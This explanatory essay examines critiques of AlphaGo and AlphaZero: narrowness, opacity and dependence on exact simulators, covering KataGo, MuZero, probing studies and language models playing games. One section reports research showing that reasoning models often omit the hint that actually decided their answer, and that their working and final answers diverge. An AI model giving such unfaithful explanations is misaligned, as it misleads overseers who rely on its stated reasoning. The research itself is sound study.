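The objection was only partly wrong, because chess, shogi and Go are similar problems. Marcus described them as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, both players see everything, nothing depends on chance and the moves are separate steps. He granted that AlphaZero's mechanisms "may well suffice" for superhuman play throughout that category, but expected them to work less well the further a task was from it. His examples of games outside it were *Civilization*, which requires decisions about building and investment under uncertainty; *Diplomacy*, which requires coalitions; and charades,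 which requires acting. DeepStack, a successful 2017 poker program, had needed related but different built-in machinery. When Marcus wrote, DeepMind had not published any results from trying AlphaZero's method outside the category.

There was also no evidence that AlphaZero could apply what it learned in one game to another. A chess player who takes up shogi already knows how to look ahead and weigh a threat, whereas AlphaZero's shogi network was trained from scratch. DeepMind had used one method to train three separate networks, each for a single game, which is a much weaker result than one program learning all three.

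### KataGo: one network for several boards and rule sets

KataGo was somewhat more flexible than almost all earlier reproductions of AlphaZero for Go, which worked with one board size and one set of rules. Wu trained a single network on square boards of every size from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19.

Two changes made this possible. The first was to the network. At several points, the network averages its signals over the whole board and adjusts the result for the board's width, so the same weights work at every size. It also receives the rules as input, with separate numbers for whether a player may make a suicidal move, which version of the *ko* rule (the ban on repeating positions) is in force, and how many points White gets as compensation for moving second.

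The second change was to vary all of these at random in the training games. At first 37.5% of the games used the full-size board and the rest used smaller ones; after two days the full-size share rose to half. White's compensation was usually close to the standard 7.5 points, but Wu let it vary much more widely in one game out of twenty. Another one in twenty was a handicap game, in which Black could get extra moves at the start on most board sizes.

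This answers a small part of the challenge from Lake and colleagues. The middle column of the table below shows what Wu's training covered. The last column is a judgement based on what AlphaZero's method requires, not on test results.

| Version of Go | Did Wu train KataGo's network for it? | Could AlphaZero's method learn it if run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Square boards, 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 | yes | yes, with a separate network for each size |
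| Larger boards, up to 38 by 38 | no | probably, at a higher cost |
| Torus, holes, hexagons and other shapes | no | probably, with a network designed for the shape |
| First Capture Go and NoGo | no | probably |
| Time Is Money Go | no | only if programmers make the clock part of the game |
| Four or more players | no | only if the network predicts a result for each player |

Even the first row does not fully match what people can do. KataGo can play on a 13 by 13 board because Wu had it practise on boards of that size. A person who has only played on the full board can play sensibly on a smaller one. KataGo shows that one set of weights can cover many versions of a game, but it doesn't show that a program can adapt to a version it hasn't practised on, which was the harder part of the challenge.

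The last column is more favourable to AlphaZero. Most of the variants are still two-player games with exact rules, so the training method could probably learn them one at a time. The limits that Lake and colleagues identified applied mostly to the trained program.

### What the field could build next

Both critiques also made predictions about the field. Lake and colleagues sympathised with the hope that deep learning would reach human-like abilities given large enough datasets, rich enough tasks and far more computing. They thought it deserved further exploration, but were "not sure it is a realistic one". Training adjusts the weights of a network whose overall design is fixed, whereas evolution also changed the brain's design over millions of years. They therefore thought it might be unfeasible to learn the human starting point from scratch through training alone, however much data there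 was. They also doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough for them to generalise as people do.

Marcus expected different kinds of tasks to need different built-in machinery. Board games needed tree search, understanding language might need operations on grammatical trees, and understanding three-dimensional scenes might need basic geometric concepts.

Neither critique ruled out broader systems. Lake and colleagues believed that researchers could build Go programs able to handle all the variants they had described, and they expected progress to come from combining deep learning with ideas from cognitive science.

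In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, the first well-known single network for hundreds of tasks. It used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating examples, many produced by specialised programs, and it often performed worse than those programs. Gato showed that a network need not be limited to one task, but it did not show that a network could pick up unfamiliar tasks as easily as a person.

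Large language models were a much bigger change. They learn mostly from text, and a user can give them a new task by describing it. Marcus's forecast about language was wrong, since these models work without built-in operations on grammatical trees. Mixed training on a very large scale also achieved far more than Lake and colleagues expected. The point about the quantity of training data still applies, since these models learn from vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

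Playing games is now one of many things that such models do. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reported that OpenAI's model played the online role-playing game without seeing the screen. It read the raw data sent by a private game server, along with files describing the quests, and finished the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. That area is for beginners, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform at expert level. But OpenAI did not build the model to play *World of Warcraft*, and the model also writes software and answers questions.

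### How well general models play chess and Go

General models have not caught up with specialist programs at board games. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated a chess rating of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 at fast games on Lichess, the chess site they used for comparison. Under the standard rating formula, Gemini's 529-point deficit means it should score about 1/(1 + 10^(529/400)) against that grandmaster, or between four and five points in a hundred games. Gemini plays like a strong amateur and is far weaker than the program that AlphaZero's method produced in 2017.

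Language models have done worse in other tests. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) reported on 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. In December 2025, the best of the leading models solved fewer than 40% of the chess puzzles in a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI (2025). These results depend on which models the researchers chose and how they presented the board. They also go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models.

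Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own chess model, Queen, whose estimated rating of 2697 is close to that of the median grandmaster. Queen connects a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) highlights the research's separate ratings for the two parts. The chess network alone is rated 2987, while the language model alone is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all of Queen's skill therefore came from the narrow chess network, so Queen is not an example of a general model mastering chess.

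Queen's training is more interesting as evidence about AlphaZero's method. Bhaskar and colleagues applied learning from search to written analysis. The model analyses the positions that follow its best candidate moves, combines the results into a better analysis of the current position, and then trains on that. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The task was still chess, and the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to check the candidate moves. But AlphaZero's central cycle, in which search produces better examples for the network to learn from, also worked when those examples were written analysis instead of move probabilities.

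There is less evidence for Go. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested a version of LoGos, a fairly small language model that other researchers had trained specially for Go. They tested whether it could recognize *atari*, a move that leaves a group of enemy stones one step from capture, which beginners learn almost at once. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions that differed by the location of one stone, so that a certain move was atari in one position but not the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move atari both times. This was only one small model, and the largest general models may do better. But the result shows that a language model can accept any question about a Go position, which AlphaZero could not, and still get a very simple one wrong.

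### Building a Go program instead of playing Go

A general system can also deal with Go by writing a program that plays it. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google, rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical in 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), he said that work that once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing. According to the notes to his published code, *AutoGo*, his best model wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo. The notes don't give the board size or how much each side searched, so the figure is hard to compare with other results.

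Jang mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He would describe an experiment, and Claude would write the code, run it, plot the results and suggest an explanation. Jang found Claude very good at this and at improving a measurable score. Earlier automatic tuning chose among settings that a person had listed in advance, while Claude could notice that one layer of a network was learning poorly and rewrite it.

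Claude was much worse at choosing what to investigate next. It would continue with unpromising experiments instead of looking for the real obstacle. Jang often had to discover faults in the system by asking Claude the right question. He thought newer models might overcome these weaknesses. The project also relied on years of published work, including KataGo's, so it shows that Claude could help rebuild AlphaGo, but not that Claude could have invented it.

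Nothing in Jang's account suggests that Claude is good at Go, and it did not need to be. DeepMind's engineers could not have beaten Lee Sedol either, but they could write a program that learned to play better than they did. A general model can likewise help build programs that play better than it does, so its chess or Go rating is a poor measure of what it can accomplish with a computer.

In 2016, adapting AlphaGo to a variant of Go, such as one played on a torus, would have required human programmers to rewrite the rules and train it again. Claude did those tasks for Jang, under supervision and for ordinary Go. A coding model that can start a training run could probably produce a strong player for a torus or a board with holes, though Jang's project did not test this. The process would be slower and more expensive than using a person, who can start playing at once. But the combined system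 would not be limited to the version of the game that its designers had in mind.

Jang also suggested, in what he called a non-rigorous argument, that DeepMind's researchers had gained skills from working on Atari, Go and *StarCraft* that later helped them build good language models. Patel was doubtful, and recalled that people used to blame Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older approaches. Jang conceded that the question was still open.

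## "It cannot explain itself": three meanings of explanation

A program that plays only Go might still have been able to tell people what it had learned about Go. AlphaGo could not. People who complained about this had at least three different things in mind:

- AlphaGo gives no reasons in words.
- People cannot read its reasons from its internals, meaning the weights of its networks and the signals that pass through them.
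- Its makers cannot say why it chose a particular move.

These complaints don't always apply together. A language model produces fluent text about its answers, but its weights are as hard to read as AlphaGo's. Researchers can partly decode a network that never produces a sentence. Even without examining the network, engineers can learn something about why a program chose a move if they change the position slightly and see whether the choice changes.

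The European Union's proposed "right to explanation" had the same ambiguity. It would let citizens demand transparency about algorithms' decisions, but legislators did not specify what "transparency" meant, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*.

### Where the complaints came from

The complaint about words appeared in October 2017 on the blog of REINS, a research project at Utrecht University. The Guardian had reported that AlphaGo Zero derived thousands of years of human Go knowledge in three days. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* replied that any such knowledge was "entirely implicit". AlphaGo could not discuss what it knew about Go or write it down, as people can, and the blogger thought that people could get at its knowledge only by playing against it. Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint about chess programs,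 which cannot explain why one move is better than another.

"Digital intuition", a *Nature* editorial published with the first AlphaGo paper in January 2016, had raised the complaint about internals. It said that because of the way AlphaGo's networks interact, "a human can hardly check its working". When a conventional program tells an engineer where to put a rivet in an aircraft wing, by contrast, the engineer can examine the program's assumptions and calculations, and the editorial said this is why other people are happy to fly. The American magazine *Reason* quoted the editorial at length.

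Reason's writer also repeated the editorial's complaint that DeepMind's own staff did not know what AlphaGo was "thinking" when it made a move. This is true only in the sense that DeepMind's engineers could not explain, in terms a Go player would use, why AlphaGo's networks produced the numbers they did. The engineers knew exactly how the networks and search arrived at a move, and could look up every number in the process.

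### What AlphaGo could report about move 37

The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human players rarely play at that stage, and professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee later said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was "merely a machine".

Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". The estimate came from the policy network, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. DeepMind had trained that network to imitate strong human players, so the figure estimates how likely such a player was to choose the move, not how good the move was. The policy network alone would almost never have played it, but the search tried it and found that it led to promising positions.

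AlphaGo could therefore supply several facts about move 37: how unlikely a person was to play it, how often the search had visited it, how likely AlphaGo was to win afterwards and which replies the search predicted. David Silver went back over these calculations after the game. They do not include the purpose of the move, whether that concerned territory, a weak group of stones or a plan for the centre of the board.

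Fan Hui, who had become an adviser to DeepMind after losing to AlphaGo, supplied that kind of explanation. The move puzzled him at first, as it did the commentators, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board. His account explains why the move was good, but it may not explain why AlphaGo chose it, because nobody could tell whether the networks had responded to the same relationships between stones he noticed.

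Google DeepMind gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. A writer in the London Review of Books (2016) called it "a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition". Nobody concluded from the lack of an explanation that Lee did not understand Go.

### How well people explain their own moves

The REINS blogger described human knowledge of Go as "largely explicit", but others who wrote about AlphaGo said nearly the opposite. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, a DeepMind announcement of the program, that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel". A researcher at Arizona State University told The Economist that professional chess players can often explain exactly why they made a move, while Go professionals talk more about general principles or intuition. Zientzia.eus' *Solving the dark paths of intuition* reports that Go experts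 usually agree on whether a move was good but cannot say why.

Both descriptions are partly right. Go players have a shared vocabulary. According to Scientific American, for example, they call shapes "light" or "heavy" and use *aji* for a position's latent possibilities. A teacher can use these words to direct a student's attention. But the vocabulary is not enough to decide which consideration matters most in a given position. For that, a strong player relies on judgement that nobody has managed to put into words. MIT Media Lab's *The Limits of Explainability* similarly describes an expert skier who cannot explain how to ski, and adds that words convey only a summary of what a person knows.

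AlphaGo could judge moves but could not explain them in words. A human professional can answer a question about a move, even if incompletely, and can be argued out of a bad reason. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the program, but it is weak evidence that the program was unintelligent, because people cannot put most of their own Go skill into words either.

### Finding human concepts in AlphaZero's network

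Hardly anyone had tried to read AlphaGo's knowledge when critics called it unreadable. Researchers at DeepMind and Google, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, later tried to do this with AlphaZero's chess network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a network that had never seen a human game represented ideas that human players use.

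They began with a list of concepts that a computer can calculate for any position. Some came from Stockfish's scoring function, such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then took 100,000 positions from human games, fed each to AlphaZero's network and recorded the signals after each layer, which is a list of 16,384 numbers. For each concept and layer, they fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept's value from those numbers:

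prediction = w · z + b

Here *z* is the list of signals, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, so most ended up at zero. The probe had to be simple because a more powerful one might have computed the concept itself, which would have revealed nothing about AlphaZero. The researchers scored the probes on 30,000 other positions. They also fitted probes to the raw board, an untrained network and random values, to make sure the information came from what AlphaZero had learned.

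Many concepts that the probes could not find in the untrained network became easy to find during training. In the 2021 preprint of the same title, McGrath and colleagues reported that from the tenth layer onwards, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

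The researchers also fitted AlphaZero's evaluations to counts of the pieces on each side. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the fitted piece values were close to those that beginners learn from books. Subtler factors, such as king safety, became important later than material. Kramnik reached a similar conclusion without seeing these results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different stages, and thought that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000, which misjudged attacks on the king.

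These findings answer part of the complaint about internals, but a probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose a move. The concepts also came from people, so the probes could not find an idea that people lack. Most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The researchers broke down the signals in later layers with a method that does not start from human concepts, but they could not explain most of what they found. They also studied the network without its search, although AlphaZero needs both to play at full strength.

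### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Several of the same researchers next looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, included the search this time. At each move, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues supposed that some idea lay behind the preference, and looked for a list of weights *v* that satisfied

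v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for the positions along the two lines, where *z*⁺ stands for the network's signals in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one. Many lists satisfy this condition, so they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size. They treated each such list as a candidate concept.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, 27.1% failed a novelty test, which compared how well each concept could be built up from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games.

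Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then took part in an experiment with 13 of the concepts. Each tried to solve about a dozen puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
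|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. White can develop a bishop to a natural square, as the grandmaster who saw the puzzle did. AlphaZero first puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the natural square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so some moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the seemingly pointless detour, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

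Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper, describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involved valuing space and active pieces above material, in positions where people would usually bring the king to safety first.

The experiment had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues called it a proof of concept. They acknowledged that the grandmasters might just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers used that comparison for their student networks but not for the grandmasters. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that people could learn what such a program knew only by playing against it, because the grandmasters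 apparently learned from examples that researchers had chosen by looking inside the network.

They learned without being given reasons in words. The method produces a list of weights and a set of puzzles, with no written description of the idea the puzzles share. The researchers wrote some descriptions themselves, but warned that these might not capture the concepts fully.

The 2023 version also tests whether the network uses the concepts it contains. The researchers found the list of weights that matched each known theme in chess strategy and strengthened that pattern in the network's signals. The network then solved more puzzles on the theme, so the pattern affected its choice of move. This is some progress on the complaint about the makers, who could otherwise only point to correlations. But it is far from a full explanation of a single move, and nobody has published one for move 37.

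### Language models give reasons, but often leave out the real one

Large language models can give reasons in words, so the complaint about words does not apply to them. Many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. The written reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* when they are.

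Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints presented the answer as someone else's suggestion, and others placed it in the question's metadata. The method resembles moving a stone on the board to see whether the program changes its move. When a hint changed a model's answer, it must have been part of the reason for that answer. Young then checked whether the model's written reasoning gave the hint as a reason.

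The most faithful model acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of such cases and the least faithful in 39.7%. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that invited agreement with someone and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than model size did. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

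These percentages are approximate because deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. But if a model leaves out a decisive reason even one time in ten, its explanations of its own decisions are unreliable.

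People who read only the final answer learn even less, because models often write down the real reason in their working but leave it out of the answer. By a rough count of keywords, models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers only about 28.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint and found that the working and the final answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The figure was below 20% for one model and above 94% for another.

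Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. Its output mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so the output is not a plain record of what influenced the answers.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it is incomplete, because it only has to correlate with what the model will do. But people may trust it too much, because a fluent explanation that omits the deciding factor looks complete, whereas AlphaGo obviously gave no explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews experiments that test written reasoning with hints and notes that they do not examine what happens inside the model.

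### Can a system build on knowledge it cannot state?

The REINS blogger's point about how knowledge accumulates is stronger than the one about the machine's inability to converse. People wrote down what they learned about Go, so each generation could start from what the last one knew, criticise it and add to it. A machine whose knowledge stays implicit seems unable to take part in this process, however well it plays. On this view, AlphaGo Zero matched the result of thousands of years of study, but not the achievement of building knowledge that others could criticise and extend.

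AlphaZero's training offers some support for the claim that it cannot explain itself. Each run starts from random weights and learns nothing from earlier runs. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess four times and compared how the networks replied to a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez. Strong players consider two replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the other reply. The networks had no way to compare their reasons, as four human experts who disagreed like this could.

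But knowledge does not have to be in words to accumulate. AlphaGo Zero improved because each round of training built on the network from the round before. Engineers can also copy a network's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a grandmaster's intuition. Schut and colleagues showed that one network's knowledge can be used to train another. After 50 passes through a small set of examples selected using AlphaZero's concepts, their student networks played positions of that kind as well as AlphaZero did after at least 10,000 further steps of self-play. People had to choose the examples and run the training, and everything the student networks learned was about chess. The REINS objection is therefore right that AlphaGo was limited, since it could not apply its knowledge to a new subject or combine it with someone else's ideas. The objection applies much less to language models, which can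 write down what they work out and read what others have written.

### Opacity is not a safeguard

The REINS blogger thought AlphaGo's achievement was smaller because it could not communicate what it knew, while the *Nature* editors saw nearly the same limitation as a reason to worry. The editors noted that deep neural networks were already analysing and recommending financial transactions, and expected them to spread through everyday life. They wrote that the machine "becomes an oracle" whose pronouncements people have to believe.

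The editors overstated AlphaGo's reliability when they called its moves "invariably correct". Less than two months later, the program lost a game to Lee. This error makes their worry more serious, because nobody would need to check the reasoning of a program that was always right.

The two lessons are compatible, because one is about what AlphaGo had achieved and the other is about relying on systems like it. But a system's inability to explain itself should not reassure anyone. Suppose two programs always make the same decisions, but only one gives reasons that people can check. Those reasons give people a chance to notice a bad decision before they act on it. The other program's decisions are no better, and without this safeguard people have to wait for the consequences to discover its mistakes.

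AlphaGo could not put anything into words, so it could not persuade or deceive anyone, and it was less dangerous for that reason. But that reflects what the program could do, not how well people understood it. AlphaGo was harmless because it could only choose where to place stones. A network that approves loans or controls machinery can be just as hard to understand and do a great deal of damage.

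The editors' worry is about misplaced trust in narrow systems. It would apply even if nobody ever built anything more general, so it does not establish that general AI is dangerous either.

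## "It needs a perfect simulator": what exact rules supplied, and what happened without them

AlphaGo's need for a perfect simulator, unlike its narrowness and opacity, came mainly from its training method. Such a simulator combines six requirements, which Kambhampati treated as one, and a real task can fail any one of them while meeting the other five.

| What the simulator provides | Where AlphaGo Zero used it | A task that lacks it |
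|---|---|---|
| Known rules | To list the legal moves and compute the position after each one | Running a company |
| A full view of the situation | The network received every stone, plus the seven previous positions | Poker |
| No chance | A move always led to the same position | Backgammon |
| Free resets | Every simulation started again from the current position | Surgery |
| Speed | 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds | Testing a drug |
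| An exact final score | Training adjusted the network to predict the winner | Writing a novel |

The network needed the earlier positions because the rules of Go forbid repeating a position, so the current stones alone don't determine which moves are legal.

Even in Go, people had to make the score exact. Human players stop when they agree on who owns what. In *Eric Jang*, the interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, Jang says strong players may stop as many as 100 moves before the end. A computer cannot score a game by agreement, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score. These rules count every stone still on the board, even those both players would consider doomed. AlphaGo Zero played its matches under the Chinese rules instead.

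### How the search used the rules

At every position it examined, AlphaGo Zero's search followed the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability the network gave the move before any search. *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move, and *N* is the total for all the moves available in the position. The designers set the constant *c*, which controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability or that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

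Suppose that a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 simulations, and *c* is 1:

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 79 | 0.80 × 10 / 80 = 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 19 | 0.14 × 10 / 20 = 0.07 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.06 × 10 / 3 = 0.20 | **0.45** |

The search tries C next, although A has the better average and the network gave C a low probability. It follows C to an unexamined position, which the network evaluates. If the evaluation is −0.35, C's average falls to 0.05 and its total to about 0.20, so the search returns to A. If it is +0.70, C's average rises to 0.40 and the search stays with C.

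The example depends on the rules program being right. If it left a captured stone on the board, the network would evaluate a position that could never arise, and the error would go into *Q*. Every later move in that line would start from the same wrong position.

AlphaGo Zero needed the simulator less for playing than for learning. Silver and colleagues tested the network from the 40-day run without search, having it play whichever move it assigned the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. Despite this large drop, the network rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search. A network trained with a simulator can therefore act quite well without one, and engineers who train robots in simulation rely on this.

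### About 1.6 trillion simulations

In the 4.9 million games of its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. If an average game lasted 200 moves, the total was

4,900,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations

Silver and colleagues report the first and third of these numbers, while the 200 is an assumption. Jang says a game played to the very end lasts 250 to 300 moves, but AlphaGo Zero usually resigned games it was clearly losing. At 300 moves per game, the total would be about 2.4 trillion.

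If each simulation were a physical action lasting one second, AlphaGo Zero's training run would take about 50,000 years. The roughly one billion moves it played would take about 31 years at the same pace. Nearly all the time would go to moves that the search considered, so a method that removed only the need to try those moves in the real environment would already be much easier to use outside games.

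### What the critics said in 2018

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said that a simulated arm obeys basic physics, but the simulation misses the details of contact between surfaces, so a robot needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap, let alone perform surgery.

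Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, anticipated the reply that a program could learn its own simulator. He saw "a huge difference" between a perfect model and a learned one, especially when the reality is complex. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that most strategic situations in real life involve hidden information. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington called games "a very, very unusual thing" and doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily. He also stressed how hard it is to choose a goal for a real task.

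Two of the six requirements already looked less important. In the 1990s, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM reached human expert level through self-play, despite the dice. In January 2017, Libratus, which Brown built with his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professional poker players over 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead, despite the hidden cards. But both games have exact rules and known odds, so a computer could simulate as many rolls or deals as its programmers wanted.

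Quanta Magazine also described two harder problems: the video game *StarCraft II*, which was "beyond the reach of AI", and protein folding, which DeepMind hoped its techniques would help explain. DeepMind made great progress on both within three years, though with quite different methods.

### *StarCraft II*: hidden information in an exact game

In *StarCraft II*, players build armies and fight in real time, and can see only the areas near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's AlphaStar. The system chose among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and DeepMind limited how quickly it could act. In anonymous online games, it rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

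AlphaStar first learned to imitate recordings of human games instead of starting from random play, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Without human examples it would almost never have discovered a good strategy, because a useful plan can require thousands of correct actions in a row before it brings any benefit. In a simplified experiment, agents trained with all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents trained without it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Exact simulation was not enough here because of the difficulty of exploring, which Langford had raised in 2016.

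Ordinary self-play was not enough either. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that always trains against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without making progress. DeepMind instead trained a league of almost 900 players over 44 days, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main players.

AlphaStar showed that a program could play without a full view of the game. During training, however, its value estimates also used the opponent's hidden information, which was available only because the simulator had access to both sides. In a simplified test, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games on average, against 22% for agents trained without it. Brown's objection therefore applied less to games than it seemed to, but it still applied to tasks such as business negotiation, where a negotiator cannot practise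 with access to the other side's private notes.

### Protein folding: data instead of play

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose function depends on the shape it folds into. Quanta Magazine compared protein folding to chess because chemists roughly knew the rules but faced too many possible shapes to check. People already played Foldit, an online game that scored the structures they folded. Perhaps a machine could play a similar game and keep trying to beat its own score.

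DeepMind did solve much of the problem with AlphaFold 2, a program that learned mostly from known protein structures rather than by playing a game. Biologists had worked out those structures over decades and collected them in a public database. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold 2 also used the sequences of related proteins from other species. In 2020 it won the field's main contest, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

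AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero's method extends to chemistry. If anything, it supports Finn, because DeepMind had no exact and fast simulator of folding and had to use real measurements. It also shows that progress is possible without a simulator where enough data exists.

### MuZero: a learned model inside the search

DeepMind addressed Bengio's point more directly. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does but without using the rules to look ahead. It has three parts, all of which are neural networks:

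1. The first turns recent positions, or recent images from a video game, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move. It outputs the next hidden state and any points that the move earns at once.
3. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look ahead, MuZero encodes the current position with the first network and then applies the second once for each simulated move. DeepMind trained the networks on positions from games that MuZero had played, feeding in the next five moves of each game. After each move, the networks had to predict which moves MuZero's search had preferred, the eventual result and any points scored. The hidden state only had to contain whatever helped these predictions, so it did not need to resemble a board.

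In AlphaZero's search, the rules determined the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned network. Its search could include illegal moves, but the network quickly learned to give them almost no probability because they never appeared in the games it trained on. The search could also continue past the end of a game, where the network was trained to keep predicting the same result.

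MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set records for average performance across 57 Atari games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to work with. These results were the clearest evidence yet against the claim that the method worked only for board games.

Bengio's distinction still mattered in the harder cases. In Go, MuZero's learned model was as useful as the exact rules even when the search ran about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, the benefit of searching further levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

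MuZero also still needed real games. It planned with its learned model but played its moves in the actual game, which returned the next position, the legal moves and the score. The strongest version used 20 billion frames on each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. With a learned model of this kind, AlphaGo Zero would have used the exact rules for about a billion played moves instead of some 1.6 trillion simulations, but a robot cannot make a billion moves. MuZero was also designed for games in which each action has one definite result, and not for games with hidden information, such as poker.

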